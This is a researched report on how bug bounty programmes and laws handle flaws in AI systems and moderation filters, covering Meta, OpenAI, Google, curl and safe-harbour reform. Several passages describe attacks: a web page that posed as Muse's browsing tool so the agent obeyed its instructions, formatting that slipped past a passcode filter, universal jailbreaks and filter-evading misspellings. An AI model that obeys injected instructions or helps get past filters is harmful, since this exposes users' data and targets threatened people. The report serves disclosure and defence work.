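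**Meta** would probably close a report about rewording a forbidden comment to get it published, even if the method worked every time. Publishing the comment creates no obvious security or privacy risk, and Meta doesn't accept reports of spam techniques. The report would have a better chance if the rewording let the reporter do something to another person's account.

**OpenAI** would have several grounds for rejecting the report if it ran such a filter on one of its own products. It excludes content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact, though threats against real people might count as such an impact. It also requires issues to be "consistently reproducible", as ITPro reported, but gives no general percentage. The 50% bar applies only to third-party prompt injection, but a triager who used it as a guide would reject a method that works 8% of the time.

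OpenAI's minimum success rate has a practical purpose, because an engineer who tried a method that works 8% of the time would have a 43% chance of seeing no success in ten attempts. But a flaw with a low success rate can still do a lot of damage when an attacker has many targets. If a web page hijacked 8% of the AI agents that visited it, a thousand visits would produce about eighty victims, and the flaw would still fall below OpenAI's minimum.

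A researcher with such a flaw can help by reporting both its success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts. She also needs more than fifty attempts, because four successes in fifty are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%, while forty in five hundred would narrow the range to roughly 6% to 11%. The extra attempts take little effort on a test page, but on a live platform they could look like an attack.

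### What 264 AI companies accept

Google, Meta and OpenAI are unusual in having detailed rules. For *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) took 264 companies from lists of AI products compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's reporting rules on bounty platforms, in search results, on its website and in its security.txt file, which tells visitors where to report a flaw. They read the 168 policies they found and used archived copies to trace how the rules on AI had changed since 2018. To check consistency, two of them independently classified the same 100 passages, and they agreed closely.

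The study found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact. Only 18% of companies (48) mentioned AI flaws, compared with 48% of companies that build AI models.

The researchers then counted how those policies treated each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Companies accepting | Companies excluding | Share accepting |
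|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages cover only the companies that mention each flaw, at most 22 of the 264. If one company changed its policy on jailbreaks, the share accepting them would move by nine percentage points. Adversarial examples are the closest match to a bypass of a moderation filter, but their 80% is based on only five companies.

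Companies may accept reports of AI flaws even if their policies do not mention AI. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has no mention of AI in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI categories to their forms, so researchers can submit AI reports to many companies that have never said whether they want them. Only seven companies in the sample explicitly rejected all AI reports. One of them, the travel site Tripadvisor, was also the first in the sample to mention AI, when it excluded its own AI product in December 2018.

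The study also compared the rules with public reports of harm. Toxic content and false or misleading information, the problems companies most often exclude, together made up 47% of press and user reports of AI incidents involving these companies. Because these reports come from journalists and the public, they probably overrepresent visible failures, and they would not include a data leak that a company quietly fixed.

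The sample covers companies that sell AI products and leaves out many firms that only use AI inside another service, so it is a poor guide to the rules of a small dating site with an automated photo filter, for example. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, before Google's AI programme and OpenAI's safety bounty existed. The conference version, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), has the same main figures and takes its title from Google's rules.

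### Should companies pay for jailbreaks?

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to send model safety problems through a separate form. It argued that these problems are not discrete bugs it can fix directly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In 2025, Google similarly argued that a bounty is the wrong format for content problems. It wants users to report them inside the product, where the report can include the model used and the context.

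Piao and colleagues quote two more reasons from Google, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. In the policies they studied, though, impossibility was the least common reason for excluding an AI flaw, given only twice. Companies more often wrote that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight times), that the model was behaving as expected (seven) or that nobody could reproduce the problem consistently (five).

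Reading reports also takes time. Anyone with a chatbot can produce a jailbreak in an afternoon, so a company that paid for each one would receive many. Bounty programs already struggle with volume, and SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that the Internet Bug Bounty had paused new submissions because of a surge in AI-assisted research.

Critics answer that the problems exist whether or not companies pay to hear about them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when a company has tested its model carefully, the remaining danger comes from what the tests missed. People already look for such failures and post them on Twitter for fun, so a reward would lead some of them to tell the company first. Piao and colleagues are also troubled that AI companies "appear to be shipping products that they acknowledge can never be fixed".

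OpenAI's biology programme suggests a way to resolve this dispute. The company wrote a fixed challenge in advance, so anyone can see whether a technique defeats it, and a technique that works on every question is much rarer than one that produces a rude joke. Anthropic has likewise extended its bounty to universal jailbreaks, in the hope that the attention will improve safeguards. Even without a perfect fix, both companies can use the reports to measure how hard their safeguards are to defeat and to strengthen them. OpenAI's 2023 argument is therefore a good reason not to invite reports of anything objectionable that a model writes, but it does not justify refusing every jailbreak report.

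Google's point about the user's own session doesn't apply to content moderation. Someone who talks a chatbot into writing a threat is usually the only person who reads it, whereas a threat that gets past a comment filter reaches its target. A company that excludes jailbreaks for this reason can't use it to exclude filter bypasses, although it may still find them hard to fix. It could limit the number of reports by accepting only techniques with a measured success rate on comments that the filter normally blocks. To avoid rewarding people for writing threats, it could also pay the reward to a charity, as Meta does for reports of scraped data.

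## What happens to a report after it is sent?

Someone at the company has to decide whether a report is valid, new and serious, pass it to people who can fix the flaw, and decide what to pay. An ordinary security bug can go through this process in about a month. Flaws in moderation and approval systems are harder to judge at nearly every stage, and in 2026 a flood of automated reports slowed triage for everyone.

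### The ordinary path

On 26 December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security testing firm AppSecure, reported a flaw in Meta's AI chatbot to the company's bug bounty program. When a user edited an earlier prompt, Meta's servers assigned an identifying number to the prompt and its answer. According to TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched*, anyone who changed that number received another person's prompt and answer. Meta fixed the flaw on 24 January 2025 and paid Hodkasia $10,000. The blogger Dissent (2025) relayed Hodkasia's statement that Meta had found no evidence of malicious use in *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content*. The public learned of the flaw in July, almost six months after the repair.

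The company, or a bounty platform that works for it, usually acknowledges the report first. A triager then tries to reproduce the flaw and checks whether someone has already reported it, since some companies, such as Google, pay only the first reporter. The triager rates the flaw's severity, which affects the urgency of the repair and the size of the reward, and sends the report to the team responsible for the product. After the company fixes the flaw and pays the researcher, either or both may publish the details.

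The flaw Hodkasia found was easy to judge. A triager could change the number and see whether a stranger's conversation appeared. Duplicate reports would have been easy to recognise because they would have described the same fault. The harm was clear, and the obvious fix was to check that the person requesting a conversation owned it.

### Why reports about abuse take longer

Suppose a researcher reports to an advertising platform that a certain page layout gets forbidden loan ads past its automated review. To confirm this, a triager needs to submit one batch of these ads with the layout and one without it.

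Rating the severity takes more work. An analyst searches last month's approved ads, finds 3,000 with the reported layout, and has people check 200 at random. If 60 of the 200 promote forbidden loans, about 900 such ads got through that month, though some would have passed without the flaw. This requires advertising records and reviewers who know the lending rules, and a security triager may have neither.

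Google described similar difficulties after its first year of rewarding reports of generative AI flaws. People instruct these products in ordinary language, which makes it harder to define a valid bug. Even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough to reproduce the behaviour. Closely related models respond differently, and later training can make a flaw disappear and come back.

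When an attempt to reproduce a reported flaw fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, they would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once.

Google also found it hard to decide when two jailbreaks are duplicates, and filter bypasses raise the same problem. Two researchers might report different misspellings that get past the same comment filter. If the company counts both as one flaw, the second researcher earns nothing, even though a repair for the first misspelling may not stop the other. If it counts them separately, one person could claim a reward for misspelling each word the filter blocks. The company could sensibly treat the reports as duplicates if a single repair stops both, but nobody knows whether it will until the repair exists.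 Google planned to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to rate their impact and recognise duplicates.

A report can be delayed further because several teams share responsibility for a moderation system. Security engineers can correct the code around a classifier, while trust-and-safety staff decide what it should block and where to set its threshold. A report that needs both groups can stall while each waits for the other to act. Boucher suspected this had happened to his team's report on text classifiers.

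Google's explanation is good evidence that these reports take more work to process. Neither it nor Meta's published annual totals include average times, so the length of the delay is unknown.

### How many reports succeed?

The published totals come from programmes that cover far more than moderation. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) and a later summary from Meta (2025) cover its whole bounty programme. eWEEK took the figures for Muse, Meta's AI agent, from an account Meta published on 2 November 2026. The last column gives the average payment per successful report.

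| Programme | Reports | Successful | Share | Paid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, generative AI, first year | over 140 | about 23 | 17% | over $50,000 | about $2,100 |
| Meta, all products, 2024 | nearly 10,000 | nearly 600 | 6% | over $2.3 million | about $3,800 |
| Meta, all products, 2025 | about 13,000 | almost 800 | 6% | over $4 million | about $5,000 |
| Meta, Muse, to November 2026 | over 630 | 64 | 10% | about $1.2 million | about $19,000 |

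Google's share can't be compared directly with Meta's, because Google counted reports that led a product team to reduce the problem, while Meta counted reports it judged valid. A better comparison is with Google's overall rate, which Google described as similar, so its generative AI reports did about as well as other reports despite being harder to reproduce.

One award of $300,000 raised the average for Muse considerably. The other 63 findings earned about $14,000 each, still several times the average for Meta's whole bounty program. Agents that read email and make payments can do more damage than most software, and Meta had reason to find their flaws quickly while millions of people were installing the app.

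None of the totals separates out reports about moderation or approval. They also leave out the reasons for rejection, so a researcher can't tell from them how many of Meta's 12,000 unsuccessful reports in 2025 were wrong and how many were duplicates or out of scope.

### Two findings that defeated Muse's safeguards

The two $90,000 findings were both ways to get past automated safeguards. One was a web page that imitated Muse's browsing tool, which worked because the agent treated the page's instructions as if they came from Muse's own software. The other was formatted text that got past Muse's passcode filter.

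The $300,000 flaw was an ordinary authentication fault, but it resembled the browsing attack because in both cases the system accepted something that looked like its own without checking where it came from. A server trusted any request that carried a label added by a program on the same machine. When Meta moved the system and added another layer of software, outside requests could carry the label too. The researcher reached conversations and access tokens on test machines used by Meta's staff, about four months before Muse's launch.

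Meta said it had fixed all of these weaknesses. It tested the browsing fix on 100 variations, but that test is weaker evidence if Meta had also trained the classifiers on them. eWEEK reports no comparable test for the passcode filter, and no outsider has confirmed either fix.

### How serious was the Muse flaw?

Companies rate the severity of reported flaws themselves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI developers often use rubrics that researchers can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has reason to rate a successful attack low. Companies dispute even the ratings of FAR.AI, Gleave's testing organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. In 2026 Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, published a shared severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but there is no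 equivalent for moderation bypasses.

A disagreement inside Meta became public on 25 September 2026, when The Information reported on an internal document about Muse. An outside researcher had used the bug bounty to report a way into a user's virtual machine, the private cloud computer that holds their emails and files. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Asianet Newsable reported that a company spokesperson confirmed this was a mistake and that Meta had lowered the rating to SEV-3.

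The argument for SEV-3 is that the attacker needed the user to ask Muse to summarise or process a malicious page, and then to click "allow" on a message that contained a security notice. Google's abuse rules likewise lower the rating of a flaw when the attack is less likely to succeed. First ratings are also often hurried, and staff may not yet have worked out every step an attacker needs.

On the other hand, people install an agent like Muse to open links for them, so the first step is a small obstacle. The second depends on how many users click "allow" without reading. If one in twenty did, an attacker whose page reached 10,000 users would get into 500 machines. Meta responded by making the warnings clearer and more prominent, which suggests that the old one was too easy to overlook. Meta could measure how often people click past the warning, which would be a better basis for the rating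 than the number of steps.

### Real data or invention?

Triage is even harder when nobody can tell whether a leak took place. Language models sometimes hallucinate, so a chatbot that displays what looks like a stranger's medical record may have leaked a real one or made one up.

Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him what appeared to be another person's health records. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, a case study on Bugcrowd's site, reconstructed what happened to his reports from the platform's activity log:

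1. A reviewer closed his first report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact.
2. He sent a second report insisting that the data was real, and the platform marked it as a duplicate.
3. He sent a third report, marked urgent.
4. The company reopened the closed report after a wider internal review had confirmed a technical fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions".
5. The report received P1, Bugcrowd's highest priority rating, and a reward of $2,000, and OpenAI reported that it had fixed the fault.

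Uzonyi's published account contradicts itself on whether the data belonged to another user. In the abstract, he states that OpenAI confirmed it did, but in the chronology on the same page he notes that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained personal or health information. OpenAI acknowledged only that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. The repair and the P1 rating are good evidence that OpenAI's software had a fault, but not that the medical record belonged to a real person.

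Uzonyi argues that the evidence never changed and that OpenAI examined it more carefully the second time. He may be right, though the internal review could have drawn on reports from other users or on records he never saw. The handling of his second report was more clearly a mistake. A duplicate check assumes that someone assessed the first report properly. If the first was closed in error, every later report of the same fault can be wrongly closed too, however good its evidence.

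He recommends that companies send reports of leaked personal data to a reviewer who can search internal records, and not close one just because the output can't be reproduced. He also thinks precise, consistent details should trigger this search. Language models easily invent precise details, so that rule would send many hallucinations to reviewers. But the search can be narrow. If a report includes an uploaded file's name or a patient number, a reviewer can check whether any user's files contain it, which is quicker than trying to reproduce the output.

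Meta faces the same question over its agent, Muse. Reuters' *Not a-Muse-d!* describes internal posts in which employees feared that Muse was showing them other people's information. One had been discussing fishing weather with Muse when it gave him the balances of two bank accounts he had never connected to it. Meta's spokesman called the examples isolated incidents and said that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations that the company had already dealt with. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Meta can search its records for those two balances, and the result would be much stronger evidence than the employee's fear or the spokesman's general statement.

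### An automated reply from xAI

Some reports never visibly reach triage. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. xAI's bounty rules excluded problems with model behaviour and directed reports of them to a safety email address, which Barton-Cooper used. The report included screenshots of seriously harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the only response was an automated reply.

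This first-hand account gives a date and clearly describes what Barton-Cooper sent, so there is little reason to doubt that no person replied. It doesn't show what happened inside the company, where someone may have read the report and changed the model without writing back. Trying the same jailbreak again some months later would have given a better indication, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't mention doing so. Their article includes no comment from the company, and the only company position it gives is the rule about where to send such reports. The case supports their proposal that an outside body receive jailbreak reports.

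One suggested reason for some companies' silence is fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a danger could later help prove negligence. This is speculative in xAI's case, and silence would offer poor protection, because the company has the report in its mailbox whether or not anyone answers it. An understaffed team or a badly monitored address would explain the automated reply just as well.

Google's in-product reporting gives researchers even less feedback. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the button for rating a response as unsafe and received no acknowledgement or way to track the complaint. A separate form for unlawful content carries a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both options let them report only a particular answer, which may be enough for a user who has seen one offensive reply but not for a researcher reporting a technique that works across many questions.

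### The flood of automated reports

The number of reports sent to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Ross McKerchar, head of security at the firm Sophos, said the sources included beginners who used AI tools without understanding the results, experienced researchers who were sometimes misled by their own AI agents, and some developers who had built systems that scan for flaws and submit reports without human involvement.

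The best documented closure is that of the bug bounty for curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. The bounty ran from April 2019 to 31 January 2026, as founder Daniel Stenberg announced in daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". A false report takes almost no effort to send, but Stenberg's team had to spend time disproving each one. The software company Nextcloud paused its own bounty in April for similar reasons.

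Then the reports to curl improved. The project returned to HackerOne in March without paying rewards, and by late April Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and almost all showed signs of AI use. About 15% or 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many more identified a lesser bug.

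Ending the payments may have discouraged people who were sending anything that might earn money. But AI tools were also improving, and people who worked on more than two dozen other open-source projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Those projects probably hadn't all just ended a bounty, so better tools probably account for much of the change. His survey was informal, as he acknowledged, and can't separate the two causes.

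Google's experience seems to contradict Stenberg's. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, citing "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Yet about 85% of reports to curl also failed to describe a confirmed vulnerability, and Stenberg considered most of them high quality. Google and curl may have received similar reports and described them differently, or Google may have received worse ones because it was still paying rewards, from $100 to $31,337.

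Google froze only part of its open-source bug bounty, though some headlines made the freeze sound broader. Poireault (2026) explains in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning how its open-source code is built and distributed, and will finish assessing the reports it had already received. Google has promised an update on the suspended part in the first quarter of 2027 but has not given a reopening date.

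These closures all affected bounties for flaws in code, not in moderation filters. But Google advised researchers to look for flaws covered by its other programmes, which could send more automated reports to the staff who assess abuse and AI flaws.

Bounty platforms have responded partly with more AI. HackerOne has introduced software agents that check reports for its customers, and Bugcrowd has changed its submission rules and detection systems. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports of which 60 are valid, roughly the proportion at Meta. A filter that rejects 95% of the invalid reports and mistakenly rejects 10% of the valid ones leaves 101 for staff to read, 54 of them valid. Staff read about 90% fewer reports, but the company misses six real flaws. Reports about moderation may be overrepresented among those six, since a claim that a classifier fails 8% of the time looks much more like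 an invalid report than a claim that changing a number opens a stranger's conversation.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has kept its bounty open. Its *Raising the bar* asks newcomers to read the list of ineligible findings and prepare a working proof of concept, a demonstration that the triager can run. This quickly exposes invented bugs, but it suits flaws that appear every time better than flaws that appear only some of the time. A researcher reporting a moderation bypass would need to send the whole comparison, including the unaltered items that the filter blocked, because a triager with hundreds of reports waiting is unlikely to build one.

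## What legal protection does a researcher have, and what may a researcher publish?

A researcher usually has to submit material the platform forbids to find a flaw in its moderation filter, so the report is also evidence that the researcher broke the rules. No general law protects people who do this in good faith. They rely on company promises, prosecutors' policies and narrow legal exceptions.

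### The risks of testing a live platform

Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid what testers do, such as uploading prohibited content, opening extra accounts or collecting data with software. Breaking the terms is a breach of contract, but a company seldom needs to go to court because it can close the account. The system under test may ban the researcher automatically before anyone at the company knows about the research. Shayne Longpre, one of the researchers behind FLARE-AI, said in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that researchers may also worry about hurting their chances of a job at the company.

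Computer misuse law carries heavier penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled in a case brought by academics who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fake profiles. It held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act, though other courts don't have to follow that ruling. Uploading an edited photograph through the ordinary form is therefore very different from hacking. Asking a support tool for control of a stranger's account is much closer to it, because success gives the researcher access to someone else's data.

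Researchers who automate their tests remain responsible for them. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, that a user who directs an AI agent to visit a website is the one accessing it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the researcher-protection project disclose.io, notes that the ruling applies only to the CFAA and its Californian equivalent and leaves Amazon's contract claims open.

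Some material is illegal to hold whatever the purpose. In the United States, a research purpose is no defence for possessing images of child sexual abuse. Prosecutors must show that the person knew what they had, so "strict liability", the term people often use, slightly overstates the rule. Federal law has a narrow exception for someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. English law has a defence of "legitimate reason", but the defendant must prove it. For terrorist manuals, British law accepts academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses for possession.

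A researcher who comes across an abuse image during a study therefore shouldn't save a copy, even as evidence. It is safer to note the address and report it to the platform and a hotline such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Some studies can avoid viewing the images. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University used hash matching to find known abuse images listed in LAION-5B, a set of web addresses for billions of pictures used to train image generators. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed about 1,000 of them, so the Stanford team did not have to look at any.

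### Meta's safe harbour clause

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against research done within its rules. Meta's *Terms & conditions* for its bug bounty authorise researchers to test the products in scope, and state that this authorisation applies under the CFAA. Because the CFAA punishes unauthorised access, the owner's permission protects the researcher more than a promise not to take legal action. Meta also waives its ordinary terms of service where they conflict with the bounty rules, but only to permit security research.

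Meta's permission doesn't cover deliberately opening company data or other people's accounts. Testers must use their own account, a test account, or one whose owner has agreed in writing. If they come across someone else's data by accident, they must stop, tell Meta what they saw, and delete the data.

Meta promises not to sue or go to the police if it determines "in its sole discretion" that the researcher complied "in all respects". A later sentence also rules out legal action over clear accidental or good-faith violations, but Meta would presumably be the first to decide what counts as clear. The model clause that CISA and its partner agencies published in July 2026 is more generous. According to *Policy Pulse*, its protection depends on whether the researcher made a "good-faith effort to comply".

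Meta's terms don't bind anyone else, so a prosecutor can act without a complaint from Meta, and a user whose messages a researcher has read can sue. If a third party takes legal action, Meta promises to make it known that it had authorised the research, which would help the researcher in court but would not end the case. Meta also does not promise to keep the researcher's account open.

The table applies the clause to some of the tests described earlier, as if the researchers had run them on Facebook.

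| Test | Position under Meta's clause |
|---|---|
| Using one of your own accounts to request a change to another | Probably authorised, since it tests security and affects nobody else |
| Submitting forbidden ads and withdrawing them before they run | Doubtful, since the flaw concerns advertising policy and may not count as a security issue |
| Recording other users' conversations | Probably not authorised without their written consent |
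| Letting a fake investment ad run to see who responds | Almost certainly not authorised, since it deceives members of the public |

Research on moderation and approval typically falls in the second row. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out the same problem for jailbreaks, which break developers' usage policies and are explicitly excluded from many security programmes, so those programmes' safe harbours may not apply. When a company puts a kind of flaw out of scope, the researcher may lose legal protection as well as the chance of a reward.

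### What prosecutors and copyright officials have decided

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy was still in force in May 2026, but as *Policy Pulse* notes, it doesn't bind courts, companies that sue, or the states, which have their own computer crime laws. Congress has not written the protection into the Act, so a later administration could withdraw it.

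The policy covers work to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The missing email check at Instagram clearly fits that description. A method of rewording threats to get them past a comment filter may not, for the same reason that it fits the CVE programme's definition poorly. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne, the bounty platform, wanted companies to offer similar protection to people who study AI safety and unintended outputs. That protection would be unnecessary if the policy clearly covered their work.

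Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and one of them already covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian refused a new exemption for research on bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption would not remove them.

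That reasoning didn't make AI research illegal, and it correctly identified the obstacle for most moderation research, which involves sending ordinary inputs to a service without bypassing any access control. It leaves some uncertainty for a researcher who has to defeat an access control to reach a model. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. By September 2026, four petitioners had asked to renew the security exemption, and *Policy Pulse* expected no serious opposition. In May, the bulletin had described an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness as the community's main request for this round.

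### Safe harbours for AI research

Where a company's control of its platform obstructs research, the company can remove the obstacle itself. Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed the normal rules of disclosure. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close researchers' accounts for such research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

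The technical part is harder to carry out, because spammers would claim to be researchers and an automated system can't tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or offer an independent review of suspensions. Reviewing suspensions afterwards is better in one way for tests of moderation, because a company that knows in advance which accounts belong to researchers could treat them differently, even unintentionally, and the test would no longer measure what ordinary users experience.

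In 2025 Longpre and a larger group repeated the call in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* and proposed a centre to coordinate reports. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quoted co-author Ruth Appel as saying that such protections work well in high-stakes cybersecurity. But account bans are a smaller problem in cybersecurity, because researchers can often test a private copy of a program, which they can't do with Facebook's filter.

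HackerOne (2026) put part of the idea into practice on 20 January with a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, and support them if a third party makes a claim. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so if a marketplace rents its image filter from a supplier, the marketplace's promise may not protect a researcher from legal action by the supplier.

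HackerOne's guidance covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as security flaws, so it suits research on moderation much better than the Justice Department's wording. Unlike Meta's clause, it says companies shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. It also says they shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively, and that a company and researcher who disagree should look to common practice. It doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if that fails.

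New programmes on HackerOne receive its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default, but the AI version applies only if the company switches it on. Switching it on doesn't widen the programme's scope. Before testing a filter, a researcher should therefore check whether the programme's page shows the AI safe harbour and whether its scope includes the filter.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

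Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence, with no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 security minister Dan Jarvis promised one. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the proposals in May 2026 said the defence would cover only scanning (probing internet-facing systems from outside) and only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the country's cyber security workforce, have this accreditation.

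Researchers would also have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. This would be awkward for ordinary bugs, since companies want proof before they act, and impossible for moderation flaws. The marketplace researcher in the earlier example had to upload 200 pictures twice and compare the rates to show that her photo edit worked.

The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The Record's sources replied that Germany, France and other countries with more permissive laws had reported no difficulty prosecuting criminals. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may be broader.

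Parliament hadn't changed the law by early September 2026. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* reported over the summer that the government still intended to change it through a forthcoming National Security Bill. Opposition politicians had tried to add a review of the defence to a different bill, on cyber security and resilience. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, arguing for the review in February. A similar amendment in the House of Lords had not been debated by 3 September, according to *Policy Pulse*. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the bill has since reached its report stage in the Lords. If passed, the amendment would only require ministers to report within a year on whether researchers need a defence.

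Latvia's draft law of July 2026 shows that the wording of a legal protection matters as much as its breadth. The law would let anyone probe the systems of essential service providers, but protection would depend partly on whether the test overloaded or endangered the system. A careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system failed. As *Policy Pulse* observed, researchers control their conduct and intentions but cannot fully control the outcome.

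### The Ad Observatory dispute

The best-known dispute over research outside a company's programme involved New York University's Ad Observatory, run by Cybersecurity for Democracy, the group that later tested election ads. From 2020, volunteers installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. The team used the data to study whom advertisers targeted and which political ads Facebook had failed to label.

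In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they stop their work and delete their data. They refused. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts and revoked their access to its advertising archive and other research tools. Laura Edelson, who led the project with Damon McCoy, said that this also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project for data.

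Facebook argued that the extension broke its rules against automated collection and gathered information about people who had not agreed to it, such as the names on ads. The researchers replied that those names belonged to advertisers and were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and concluded that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Mozilla's finding supports the researchers on the main factual question, although a company has reason to be wary of software that copies its pages.

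Facebook also cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to justify its action. Two days later, the FTC's acting consumer protection director, Samuel Levine, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the agreement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook did not restore the accounts in response. It never had to prove in court that the researchers had done anything unlawful, so a safe harbour that only ruled out lawsuits would not have helped them.

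### Data access under the Digital Services Act

European law now gives some researchers a right to data from large online services. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 39 requires them to publish an archive of their ads with the main targeting criteria, which is part of what the Ad Observatory was trying to collect. Article 40 gives researchers two further kinds of access.

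The first covers data that is already public on the platform. It is open to researchers at universities and non-profit bodies who are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access, including by forbidding researchers in its terms to collect public data themselves.

The second covers internal data and has been available since 29 October 2025. A researcher must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, which for Meta, TikTok, Google and X is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or elections, or the platform's measures against those risks. The Commission's detailed rules give data on content moderation systems as an example of what researchers can request.

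With a platform's complete records, a researcher could answer questions that no outside test can. For example, they could compare how often Facebook reverses its removals on appeal in Polish and in German, to see whether wrongful enforcement falls mostly on speakers of one language. The records are less useful for finding bypasses, because a post that passed the filter unnoticed isn't recorded as a mistake.

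Article 40 does not authorise anyone to submit forbidden ads, alter photographs or request changes to an account. A researcher with approved access would need the same permission as anybody else to run such a test. Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request if access would create significant security vulnerabilities or expose trade secrets, and they might object on those grounds to sharing data that shows exactly what a filter misses. A freelance bug hunter with no institution can't use Article 40.

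### What a researcher may publish

Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act must publish their results free of charge, but someone who reports a flaw through a bug bounty may have promised not to publish it.

Meta's terms are fairly permissive, but researchers must give Meta a "reasonable time" to investigate and fix the flaw before they publish or share anything about the report. The terms give no number of days, so a researcher should agree on a date with Meta in writing. A researcher who publishes too early could be found not to have complied "in all respects" and lose the safe harbour. The rule also restricts telling another company that has the same flaw.

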